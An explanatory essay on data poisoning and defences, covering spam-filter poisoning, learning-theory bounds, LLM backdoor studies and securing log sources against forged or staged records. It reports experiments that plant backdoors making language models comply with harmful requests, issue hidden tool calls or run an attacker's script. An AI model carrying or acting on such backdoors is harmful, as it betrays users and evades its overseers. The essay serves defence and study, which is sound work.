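# Data hygiene and data health as defences against the poisoning of machine-learning systems

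## How a training set is poisoned, and what data hygiene means

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. A spam filter, for instance, infers its rules from thousands of messages that people have already sorted into junk and legitimate mail, so anyone who can influence those messages can influence the rules. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds, changes or removes training data to make the resulting model behave as the attacker wants. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest worry about deploying machine learning, and lists several cases in which members of the public have already poisoned systems. Much of the defence is ordinary care with data, loosely called "data hygiene".

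### One spam filter, from collection to retraining

A company might run a single spam filter for all its staff. The filter learns from a training set, the pool of example messages that the company has collected. Every email that arrives joins the pool, so an outsider can add to it by sending one. Larger systems are exposed in the same way. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that online hubs and collection services supply many of the datasets behind leading models. It cites the downloadable copies that Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, periodically releases. Data can also be altered on its way into the training set. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) considers both insiders and attackers who intercept files between two machines on a network and alter them.

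The messages then stay on a server until training begins. An outsider would have to break in to reach them, but an administrator with write access to the archive can edit, add or delete messages directly.

Each message also needs a label, either "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail), which the filter learns to predict. Staff supply the labels when they press the junk button, so ordinary users can corrupt the training data. An employee might mark a supplier's invoices as spam, maliciously or by accident. Labels from the public are even less reliable. Cinà and colleagues describe a group of extremists who submitted photographs of portable ovens under an antisemitic false label to skew Google's image search.

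Training turns each message into features, the measured properties that the model uses as input. For a spam filter, these are mostly the words in the message. The software then uses the features and labels to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its verdicts. A simple filter has roughly one parameter per word, which scores how strongly that word suggests spam. An insider can tamper with the training program itself. If the company pays another firm to do the training, that firm controls everything except the data it was given, and the customer can do little more than test the finished model on examples of its own. These tests may miss an attack, because a well-designed one leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary examples intact (Hershkovitz 2026, *Data Poisoning Primer*).

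The filter's parameters stay fixed while it is in service, so outsiders can send it messages, and sometimes find out which ones got through, without changing it. But each week the company retrains the filter with the latest mail included, so whatever an attacker sent that week becomes training data. The delay between receiving data and learning from it can be short. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with the public in 2016, and users taught it to make offensive statements.

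Large language models, the text-generating systems behind current chatbots, go through these stages several times. Developers train them first on huge, only partly checked collections of web text, then on smaller sets of instructions with model answers, and then on people's ratings of their replies. Hershkovitz thinks an attacker could exploit every step and could influence the smaller sets more easily, but describes such attacks on deployed language models as still largely theoretical.

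### The Berkeley taxonomy

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a classification of attacks on learning systems that later surveys still largely follow. The version in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) has three axes.

Attacks can be classified by their influence, the kind of harm they do, and their specificity. A causative attack changes the training data and, through them, the model. An exploratory attack leaves the model unchanged and probes it for weaknesses, often by sending it inputs and observing its outputs. An integrity violation lets harmful input through, as when spam reaches the inbox, while an availability violation blocks so much legitimate input that people stop using the system. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the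 system's responses to infer confidential information about its users or its training data. Specificity ranges from a targeted attack on one message to an indiscriminate attack on a whole class of them.

Barreno and colleagues illustrate the classes with spam. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might first send a harmless message that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that considers only single words cannot tell them apart. If it learns to treat the harmless one as legitimate, it will also let the sales pitch through when the campaign starts. This is a causative integrity attack, whereas common spammer tricks such as misspelling telltale words are exploratory.

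Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds training examples that contain a particular pattern, the trigger, with a label the attacker chooses. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label, but behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger.

### What poisoning is not

Evasion means shaping an input so that a finished model misjudges it. NIST, the American standards institute, gives the example of stray road markings that send a driverless car towards oncoming traffic. The markings do not change the data used to train the car's software, so inspecting that data would not reveal them. Prompt injection also works on a finished model. An attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read while doing a task, and the model follows them. The glossary entry CyberDefenders' *Data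 Poisoning* places poisoning before a model's release, and evasion and prompt injection after it.

People use the term "poisoning" less consistently for systems that look up documents while they answer. Hershkovitz also counts tampering with those documents as poisoning, and there is a case for this, since a planted web page may reach a model through its training set or through a search at run time. The narrower sense, which covers only training data, is more useful to a defender because the remedies differ. If an operator deletes a bad document that the system looks up, the model will stop reading it, but a model that trained on the document keeps the effect until somebody repairs or retrains it.

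Evasion can also lead to poisoning, because a spam message that slips past the company's filter may enter the next training set labelled as ham if nobody reports it.

### Hygiene, health and robust training

Data hygiene covers the practices that control where training data come from, who can change them and who can learn about them. Data health is the condition of a dataset, measured by its completeness, freshness, label consistency and agreement with earlier data. One can be good while the other is bad. A company may sign every file and restrict every password, yet a faulty export may have dropped half of a month's mail from its archive. Conversely, a dataset may be recent, complete and correctly labelled even though an attacker wrote some of its records.

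Neither "data hygiene" nor "data health" has a standard definition. For attacks, NIST (2025) has published a taxonomy and glossary meant to give the field a common language, but writers on defence use their own terms. SecureWorld's *AI and Data Security*, a trade-press summary of official guidance, classes validating and sanitising data as "data hygiene". Anomali's *Data Hygiene for AI Security* (2026), a vendor blog post, uses the phrase for being selective about how much security data to take in, mainly to limit volume and noise. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, recommends controlled access rights, trustworthy sources and cryptographically signed datasets, and groups them under the management and integrity of training data.

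The nearest established term for "data health" is data quality. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats a widely used definition, data "fit for use by data consumers", and lists completeness, accuracy, consistency, timeliness and accessibility among the most common dimensions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that teams track averages, percentiles and the percentage of missing values, and monitor separately for drift, a change in the data over time that can happen without an attacker. Guidance from the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, and its partner agencies also separates drift from malicious changes, dividing the risks to AI data into the supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift.

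Robust training defends a system by changing the learning algorithm so that bad examples do less damage, and it can leave the dataset unchanged. The idea comes from statistics. Suppose a system takes the mean of readings from ten thermometers. An attacker who controls one thermometer can move the mean to any value by reporting an extreme enough number. If the system takes the median, the attacker needs to control about half of the thermometers to do the same. Statisticians call that threshold the breakdown point, and Barreno and colleagues suggest using it to compare learning methods.

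Data sanitisation, the removal of suspicious examples before training, belongs on the data side of this line, and *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) also treats it separately from robust training. Other surveys group the two together. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), for example, classes both the detection of anomalous data and a method that aims to train a clean model directly on a poisoned dataset as training-time defences. It judges most such defences largely ineffective when the poisoned examples look statistically normal, so developers who use robust training still need to know where their data came from.

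### The SpamBayes experiments

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes the poisoning of SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The filter is simple enough for a reader to follow the attack by hand.

SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (honest) and 1 (spam). If *a* is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and *b* the share of honest messages that contain it, the raw score is *a* / (*a* + *b*). The filter then moves the score towards a neutral starting value if it has seen the word only a few times. To judge a new message, it takes up to 150 of the words with scores furthest from 0.5, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines the remaining scores into one number with a standard statistical method for pooling independent tests. It labels the message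 "ham" (honest) if that number is 0.15 or below, "spam" if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

The attacker in the experiment can send mail that ends up in the training set, but all of it is labelled as spam. This restriction is realistic because the messages are spam, and a careful human labeller would mark them that way. In the dictionary attack, each message contains a whole dictionary, so training on these messages raises the filter's spam score for thousands of ordinary words.

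Suppose the company has 5,000 spam and 5,000 honest messages, and the surname of one of its suppliers appears in ten of the honest ones and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. Then 101 dictionary messages that include the surname are added to the spam, making up about 1% of all messages. The surname now appears in 2% of spam and 0.2% of honest mail, and its score rises to about 0.91. The score of a common word rises much less. If "meeting" appears in 500 honest messages and 20 spam ones before the attack, its score goes from 0.04 to 0.19. Most of the damage comes from rare words, although, as Huang and colleagues note, they are also less likely to appear in the mail that the attacker wants to block.

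Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, drawn from a public collection based on the Enron company's email. They varied the attacker's share from 0.1% to 10%. At 1%, or 101 messages, a list of 90,000 words common on Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups, made the filter misclassify 36% of honest mail. An ordinary English dictionary of about 98,600 words did less harm, because it lacked the slang and misspellings of real correspondence. Barreno and colleagues later broke the damage down by vocabulary, again with 1% attack mail but in inboxes of only about 1,000 messages:

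| Attacker's vocabulary | Honest mail delivered | Marked "unsure" | Marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Common Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list caused the filter to misfile 53% of honest mail in these small inboxes, compared with 36% in the large ones. This is probably because more words in a small inbox have little or no history in honest mail to offset the attack.

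The share of messages somewhat understates the size of the attack, because dictionary messages are very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of the mail, the attack messages contained between six and seven times as many words as the entire original training set. Anyone who monitored the length of incoming messages would have noticed.

A focused attack is harder to spot. The attacker knows roughly what one particular message will say, such as a rival's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words likely to appear in it. The attack works better when the attacker guesses more of those words. In the 1,000-message inboxes, with 1% attack mail, 78% of the target messages still reached the inbox when the attacker guessed 10% of their words. That fell to 30% when the attacker guessed 30% of the words, to less than 6% at half the words, and to zero at 90%. The original experiment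 found a similar effect. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, sending 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

These figures are dated, since they describe a word-counting filter from 2008. The same researchers stopped the dictionary attack with a test that rejects harmful messages before training, though focused messages mostly passed it. The attacker's share of the training data also matters somewhat less now, because later work on language models found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The mechanism is less dated. The attacker did not break into any system or falsify any label, and the filter learned correctly from the mail it received.

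### Seven measures

Seven practical measures address different points of this pipeline. Monitoring data quality is part of data health, filtering edits the dataset directly, and the other five measures are data hygiene.

| Measure | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Securing the sources of logs | Did the recorded event happen, and did the right machine report it? |
| Securing stored data | Has anyone altered the data since collection? |
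| Handling public datasets with care | Does the downloaded copy match the one that its curators examined? |
| Monitoring data quality | Do the new data differ from the old, and is an attacker the cause? |
| Filtering training examples | Which individual examples would make the model worse? |
| Keeping features and parameters secret | How much can an attacker work out about the model in advance? |
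| Limiting feedback | What can an attacker learn by trying inputs, and how much of that input returns as training data? |

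## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

A poisoning attack can be measured by the share of the training set that the attacker controls or by the number of poisoned examples. The SpamBayes results use the share, and 1% of the mail was enough to cripple the filter. For a fixed dataset the choice makes no difference, since 1% of 10,000 messages is 100 messages. It matters once the dataset grows, because the same share is then a larger number of examples.

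A developer might train a language model with 13 billion parameters on about 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An attacker who needed 0.1% of that text would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and still more for a larger model. If 250 documents were enough regardless of the dataset's size, the attacker could use the same 250 for both models. A larger dataset would then make the attack easier, because it draws on more sources and so offers more places to plant text.

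Filters also have to be much stricter if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the dataset. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and a filter removes 97% of them, the 300 that survive are a negligible share of a web-scale dataset but still number more than 250. To leave fewer than 100, the filter would have to remove over 99%.

### The Kearns and Li bound

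The classic result in learning theory limits the share of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li consider a learner that must find a rule that misjudges less than a fraction *e* of the positive examples and less than a fraction *e* of the negative ones. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a fixed probability that it comes from an adversary, who can supply anything. Kearns and Li proved that no learning method can guarantee an error below *e* if that probability is *e* / (1 + *e*) or more. For an error of 5%, the limit is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%. For 10%, it is about 9.1%.

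The proof constructs two situations that yield identical training data. For example, at each of two companies, 95% of spam is adverts for pills and 95% of honest mail comes from colleagues. At the first company, the other 5% of spam is newsletters and the other 5% of honest mail is invoices. At the second, these are swapped, because the invoices are fraudulent and the staff want the newsletters.

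An attacker at the first company replaces 4.8% of the spam examples with invoices and 4.8% of the honest examples with newsletters. The genuine newsletters in the spam pile now make up 5% of the remaining 95.2%, which is also 4.8%, so the pile contains as many newsletters as invoices. The same is true of the honest pile. An attacker at the second company can produce the same two piles by making the opposite substitutions. Since the piles don't show which company they came from, the filter's classification of newsletters and invoices can only be a guess. A wrong guess misfiles 5% of the spam and 5% of the honest mail.

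Collecting more mail from the same sources would not help, because the attacker's share would stay the same. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* restates that the limit holds for any number of examples, and adds that a learner needs more and more examples as the attacker's share rises towards the limit.

The bound assumes an adversary who knows the true rule, the distribution of the examples and the internal state of the learner, and who has unlimited computing power. The guarantee must also hold for every possible distribution, including contrived ones like the two companies above. Real attackers know less and real mail is less contrived, so a filter might do well even with more than 4.8% of its data poisoned.

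Staying under the limit doesn't guarantee safety either. Many systems choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a construction in which such a learner can fail once the poisoned share slightly exceeds *e*/2 (2.5% in this example). Kearns and Li show that roughly this approach works, given enough data, if the share is below *e*/4. Accidental errors are far easier to tolerate, and some learners can cope with random mislabelling at rates close to half.

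The bound's most important restriction for a defender is that it applies only to accuracy on ordinary examples, which a backdoor barely affects. A model could meet a very strict error target and still contain a backdoor.

### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of a backdoor attack depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned documents. Earlier experiments on pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses web text, had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and varied other conditions.

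They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight configurations three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random positions in the data, for a total of 72 models.

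Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The attack succeeds if the model produces gibberish after the trigger but otherwise writes normally. To measure this, the team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is a measure of how unpredictable a text is. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

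The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell more than 20-fold with little change in the effect. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of every size.

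Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from a partway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean version on standard benchmarks.

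The pattern held in fine-tuning, the later training on smaller datasets. Here the backdoor made Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The team fitted formulas to these results in which the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a hundredfold increase in data adds only a handful of poisoned examples. They caution that other formulas might fit equally well.

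The count may matter so much because larger models see more clean data but also need fewer examples to learn something, two effects that Souly and colleagues point out may roughly cancel. Another likely reason is that if a trigger never appears in ordinary text, more clean documents provide no evidence against the backdoor. Similarly, a word that never occurs in legitimate mail keeps its bad score in SpamBayes however much legitimate mail arrives.

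The study leaves open whether behaviours more complex than producing gibberish, which is nearly harmless, would need more examples. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters. It did not establish whether the backdoors would survive realistic later training, and in its small tests corrective training largely removed them. Anthropic's summary limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects on the same grounds that the study does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

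### Follow-up experiments

Later fine-tuning experiments support the view that the count matters, but not the particular number. *SilentCall* (2026) used 161 runs to test whether poisoning could make a 4-billion-parameter model issue hidden tool calls, which are commands to outside software that the user does not see. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer someone called Michael in German with 500 poisoned examples but not with 400.

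| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Where the backdoor took hold | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | Between 100 and 250 documents | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 | Replies in German | 50 to 90 examples | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden tool calls | 750 to about 1,000 examples | 795 to 3,181 examples |
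| *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuning | German for one person | 400 to 500 examples | 100,000 examples |

The teams defined success differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the number of poisoned examples needed varies more than tenfold with the model, the behaviour and the training settings. In one of the GPT-3.5 tests, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, cut the number from 90 to 20. A developer therefore cannot assume that fewer than 250 poisoned examples are harmless.

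The most serious follow-up is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, in which Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data to plant a backdoor in an agent, a model that runs commands on the user's computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run an attacker's script. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, it survived the usual later stages of training on clean data. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the model with 4 billion parameters issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of test requests, compared with 52% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 0.6 billion.

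So harmful backdoors can survive clean later training, but this attack used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training data. Hu and colleagues also tried fewer documents with a less effective trigger, a rare string of characters. The success rate fell from 20% with the full number to 0.8% with a tenth as many, and was 1.4% with 2,500. Each figure comes from a single run, and they attribute the higher rate with 2,500 documents to noise. They kept the training set at 100 billion tokens throughout, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data fell together, and the experiment cannot show which mattered. The results do suggest that a few hundred documents would not be enough for this attack at this scale.

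### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

In May 2025, five months before the 250-document study, the NSA and its partner agencies advised developers to add clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. They suggested data augmentation, which creates slightly altered copies of existing examples. Their advice applies only if the poisoned examples are few and the developer adds the clean data during training.

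For backdoors, the evidence is mostly against this advice. In the pretraining experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed without extra dilution, and 250 succeeded even with more than 20 times as much clean data. Dilution could therefore make a difference only for attacks using between 100 and 250 documents. Augmentation could make matters worse. If a developer who doesn't know which documents are poisoned makes ten versions of everything, 250 poisoned documents become 2,500 and their share stays the same.

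Extra clean data can also help hide an attack. In the *SilentCall* runs, backdoored models reliably behaved normally on inputs without the trigger only if they were trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. Of the 36 models that met this condition, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary inputs.

Dilution does work in some circumstances, such as when an attack has barely enough poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* tested models that learned from data in batches of 128 examples. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average, which happens when the training set exceeds 64,000 examples. With 1,500, the effect persisted up to 400,000 clean examples, although a batch then held only about half a poisoned example on average. One per batch does not seem to be a general threshold either.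 In the largest run by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor still took hold with about one poisoned document per billion tokens, which is far more text than a batch holds.

Dilution is also a sound response to attacks on overall quality, where the poisoned share still matters. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 messages used to train a company's filter, or 5%, are poisoned. That is above the Kearns and Li limit for an error of 5%. Adding 15,000 trustworthy messages would cut the share to 2%. The worst-case argument would no longer apply, although the filter could still make mistakes.

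There is similar evidence for language models. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law, *C* × *s*^*a*, where *s* is the corrupted share and *C* and *a* are fitted constants. Adding clean data lowers *s* and therefore the damage. The constants changed with the model's size and the stage of training, so developers would have to measure them for their own systems.

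Clean data can weaken a backdoor more when it comes after the poisoned examples than when it is mixed with them. When Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples in fine-tuning Llama, 100,000 clean examples barely weakened the backdoor. When they trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on clean ones, the backdoor had almost disappeared after a similar amount of clean data. It faded more slowly in Pythia. These results suggest training on the least trusted sources first and the most trusted last, though the results of Hu and colleagues show that a clean final stage does not guarantee protection.

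Corrective examples can work even faster. Souly and colleagues took a GPT-3.5 model with the German backdoor and trained it on about 100 German questions with English answers, which cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. The examples did not need to include the trigger, but the researchers did need to know which behaviour to correct, and a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not know this.

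All of this assumes that the added data are clean. Mixing in clean data also weakened the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), but only when the defender had enough data they could trust. Collecting more data from the same open sources does not meet that condition. If attackers control a constant share of those sources, doubling the dataset doubles the number of poisoned examples.

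## Securing the sources of log data

Adding clean data helps only if a developer knows which sources to trust. Knowing this is especially hard in security work, because attackers write some of the data. Computers, network devices and applications keep logs, which are records of events such as logins, payments and downloads. One line might record that the account "mbrown" logged in to the finance server from a particular address at 08:14.

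Companies use logs to trace faults, investigate break-ins and train detectors. Intrusion detectors learn what ordinary activity looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which agencies from the United States, Britain and several other countries co-wrote in 2024, recommends deriving a baseline from the normal behaviour of accounts, software and network traffic. Fraud detectors learn from payments and the disputes that follow them. Malware detectors learn from program files and logs of what programs do when they run.

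The training is ongoing because attackers keep changing their methods. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

The people a detector monitors also produce its training data. Employees create login records, for example, and fraudsters create payment records. Outsiders can add text to logs too. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that required no account or inside knowledge. The attackers sent malformed requests to a system's public interface, and the resulting error records quoted the requests, which put text of the attackers' choice in the logs. The attack targeted a language-model agent that reads logs while repairing faults and did not involve training, but a detector trained on the same logs would take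 in the same text.

### Forged, missing and staged records

A forged record describes an event that did not happen, or gives false details of one that did. A record is missing when the log does not show an event that happened. A staged record is accurate, but the attacker caused the event to mislead the people or systems that learn from it.

Suppose an intruder has taken over the mbrown account and wants to copy the customer database without setting off an alarm. They could forge records showing that the account has copied files every night for a year. They could delete the records of their copying, so that no analyst labels it as theft. Or they could copy a few harmless files every night for a month, which the log would record accurately, and let the detector learn that this is normal.

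A missing record can also produce a false label. Payments that nobody disputes usually count as legitimate, so if some dispute records fail to arrive, the fraudulent payments they report enter the training set labelled as legitimate.

Accurate log records can harm a detector trained on them even if nobody produced them to mislead it. The Australian guidance describes Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that has targeted critical infrastructure since mid-2021 using valid passwords and tools already installed on its victims' machines. The guidance considers the group's behaviour abnormal enough to detect against ordinary activity. Detection would be harder for a company that drew its baseline from a period when the group was already in its network.

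### Authenticating the sender

Some older logging protocols accept messages from anyone and record whatever machine name they contain, so an attacker on the network can send records in another machine's name. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends sending logs over TLS 1.3, a standard encryption protocol, and using cryptographic checks to confirm that nobody has changed them. TLS usually proves the identity of the receiving server but not of the sender, so the company also has to issue each machine its own certificate and reject records from machines without one. A digital signature on each batch of records lets the company verify the batch's origin after it arrives.

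This stops impostors, but a signature only proves which machine sent a record. An intruder who controls the finance server can sign false records with its key. An attacker may not even need that control if an application on the server is vulnerable to log injection, which Pasquini and colleagues also discuss. In log injection, the application copies a user's text into its log without encoding it properly. If the text contains a line break followed by something formatted like a log entry, the log appears to contain an extra event, and the server signs it with the rest.

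Developers can prevent this by encoding user-supplied text before logging it. Pasquini and colleagues go further and remove such text from telemetry (logs, performance measurements and traces of requests). In their tests this reliably blocked the attacks without making the agent worse at diagnosing faults, which depends little on user-written text. Removing the text would suit a detector that learns from times and counts, but a detector of web attacks may need the text of the request, which contains the attack.

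Signing does not protect against staged events, because the intruder's nightly copying happens on the real server, through a real account, and produces records with valid signatures.

### Keeping records from disappearing

Intruders often delete or alter the logs on a machine they have broken into, and some devices overwrite old entries when their storage fills up. Forwarding each record to a separate collector as soon as the machine writes it addresses both problems. If a finance server exports its log only once a night, an intruder has up to 24 hours to edit an entry before it is copied. Immediate forwarding reduces that to seconds, after which the intruder would have to break into the collector as well.

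The Australian guidance recommends putting the collector on a separate or segmented network, backing it up, and letting only people with a justified need modify or delete records. Write-once retention is stricter because the storage blocks all changes and deletions, even by an administrator, until a set date. These measures do not protect records that a compromised machine never sends to the collector.

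The collector should therefore raise an alert when a source stops sending records. Some machines normally log very little, so each one should send a short message at fixed intervals to confirm that it is still working. Sources should also number their records so that gaps are visible. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends a similar check, comparing the events a client sends with those the analytics system receives. But an intruder with full control of a machine can keep sending the regular messages, delete records and renumber the rest.

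A company also needs a source of logs that an intruder does not control. An intruder can delete the server's record of a large transfer, but a router elsewhere may still have recorded 40 gigabytes leaving the building. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, practical guidance from a team that builds open-source detection software, gives the example of an attacker who poisons a machine's logs but cannot alter the network's, so comparing the two exposes the mismatch. The comparison can also expose forged records, such as a login from another machine with no matching network connection. It is limited because encryption hides the content of most traffic and actions within one machine leave no trace on the network.

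Comparing logs requires synchronised clocks. If the server's clock is ten minutes slow, a real transfer looks like two unrelated events, or like a forgery. The Australian guidance recommends several accurate time sources and a single time standard, UTC, across all systems. The collector should also stamp each record with its time of arrival. Abstractions Lab advises companies to train on periods they know to be clean, and an intruder might try to slip records into such a period by backdating them. With arrival times, a record dated March that arrived in June would stand out.

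### Limiting what a staged event can do

The router's and server's records of a staged event match because the event did happen. Other records can still cast doubt on it. The company's schedule may show no job that matches the nightly copying, or leave records may show that mbrown was on holiday. The Australian guidance lists logins during leave, and logins that do not match building access records, among its examples of anomalous behaviour. A patient attacker would avoid both anomalies by acting while the employee was at work.

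Delaying the use of log data gives the company time to discover a break-in before the affected records reach the detector. A 30-day delay would catch some break-ins, but the Australian guidance notes that malware can sit on a network for 70 to 200 days before doing any obvious damage, and that companies sometimes take up to 18 months to discover an incident. Waiting that long would leave a detector badly out of date. Ceschin and colleagues report that 30% of the Windows malware released each day may belong to unknown families.

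One compromise is to delay only the examples of normal behaviour, since those are what the intruder wants to corrupt, and to use confirmed attacks straight away. The company should also store the source and date of every training row. If it discovers in December that someone broke into a server in May, it can then remove that server's rows and retrain. It needs the logs to do this, so 18 months is also a sensible minimum time to keep them.

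There is little published evidence on such curated archives. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that research on poisoning in factories and utilities has focused on detectors that learn continuously, but many operators train theirs offline on archived process data.

A limit on each source's share of the data works even when nobody notices the attack. Suppose the training set has 10 million rows, and no source may supply more than 0.5%, or 50,000 rows. An attacker who controls three sources can then supply at most 150,000 rows, or 1.5%. Even if the attacker forces one machine to produce a million records a day, the company takes only 50,000 of them. It should pick them at random, since an attacker could easily arrange to supply the first 50,000.

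The limit on each source's share of the training data has to suit the number of sources. At 0.5%, the company needs at least 200 sources to fill the training set. With only 50, the limit must be at least 2%, which would let an attacker who controls three sources supply 6%.

An overall limit can also be too high for rare events. If only 20,000 of the 10 million rows record attacks, one source limited to 50,000 rows could supply all of them. The company should therefore also apply the limit within each category. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends watching for this kind of imbalance, such as one source accounting for 90% of the bad results reported for a tool.

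A limit of 1.5% is too high to protect a detector as fragile as SpamBayes, which failed at 1%, and backdoors are a much bigger problem. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on a public collection of network-traffic records and planted backdoors that made attacks look harmless. For brute-force attacks, which repeatedly guess passwords, the backdoor worked 28% of the time when they poisoned 0.001% of the training data, 79% at 0.002% and every time at 0.005%. In a set of 10 million rows, 0.005% is 500 rows, a hundredth of one source's allowance.

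To keep each source below 0.005%, a company would need more than 20,000 sources. Spelter and colleagues tested only one dataset and one type of model, and they altered the training data directly instead of sending traffic through a real network. Still, some of the most effective triggers were timing measurements, and anyone who sends traffic can change its timing. Limits per source are therefore a reasonable defence against attacks on overall quality, but not against backdoors.

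### If the attacker can create new sources

The calculation fails if sources are easy to create. If the company counts each free account as a source, an attacker could open 100 accounts and supply 50% of the rows without any account exceeding the 0.5% limit. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

The best defence is to define a source as something that is hard for attackers to get in large numbers. For internal logs, a source might be a machine that the IT department has enrolled, since an intruder cannot easily enrol more. For a payment service, it might be a verified bank account or a business customer, and accounts that share a bank card or device would count as one source. IP addresses are a poor choice because attackers can rent them or use other people's infected computers.

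Where new sources are unavoidable, they can share one cap. Suppose all accounts less than 90 days old may together supply no more than 1% of the rows. An attacker with three established sources could then supply at most 2.5%, however many new accounts they opened. They could get around the cap by waiting until those accounts were 90 days old. The company could respond by limiting how many accounts leave the shared group each month, but it would then learn more slowly from honest newcomers.

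### Labels have sources too

A detector's labels come from analysts, antivirus programs and shared threat reports. A company should treat each of these as a log source, with its own authentication, limits and cross-checks.

Changing only the labels can do a lot of damage. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, worked with more than 20 million records of network traffic, some from computers infected with botnet malware. They made small changes to malicious records, such as lengthening a connection by one to five seconds, and put them into the training data with a "benign" label. Detectors that had recognised the altered traffic before retraining were much worse at it afterwards.

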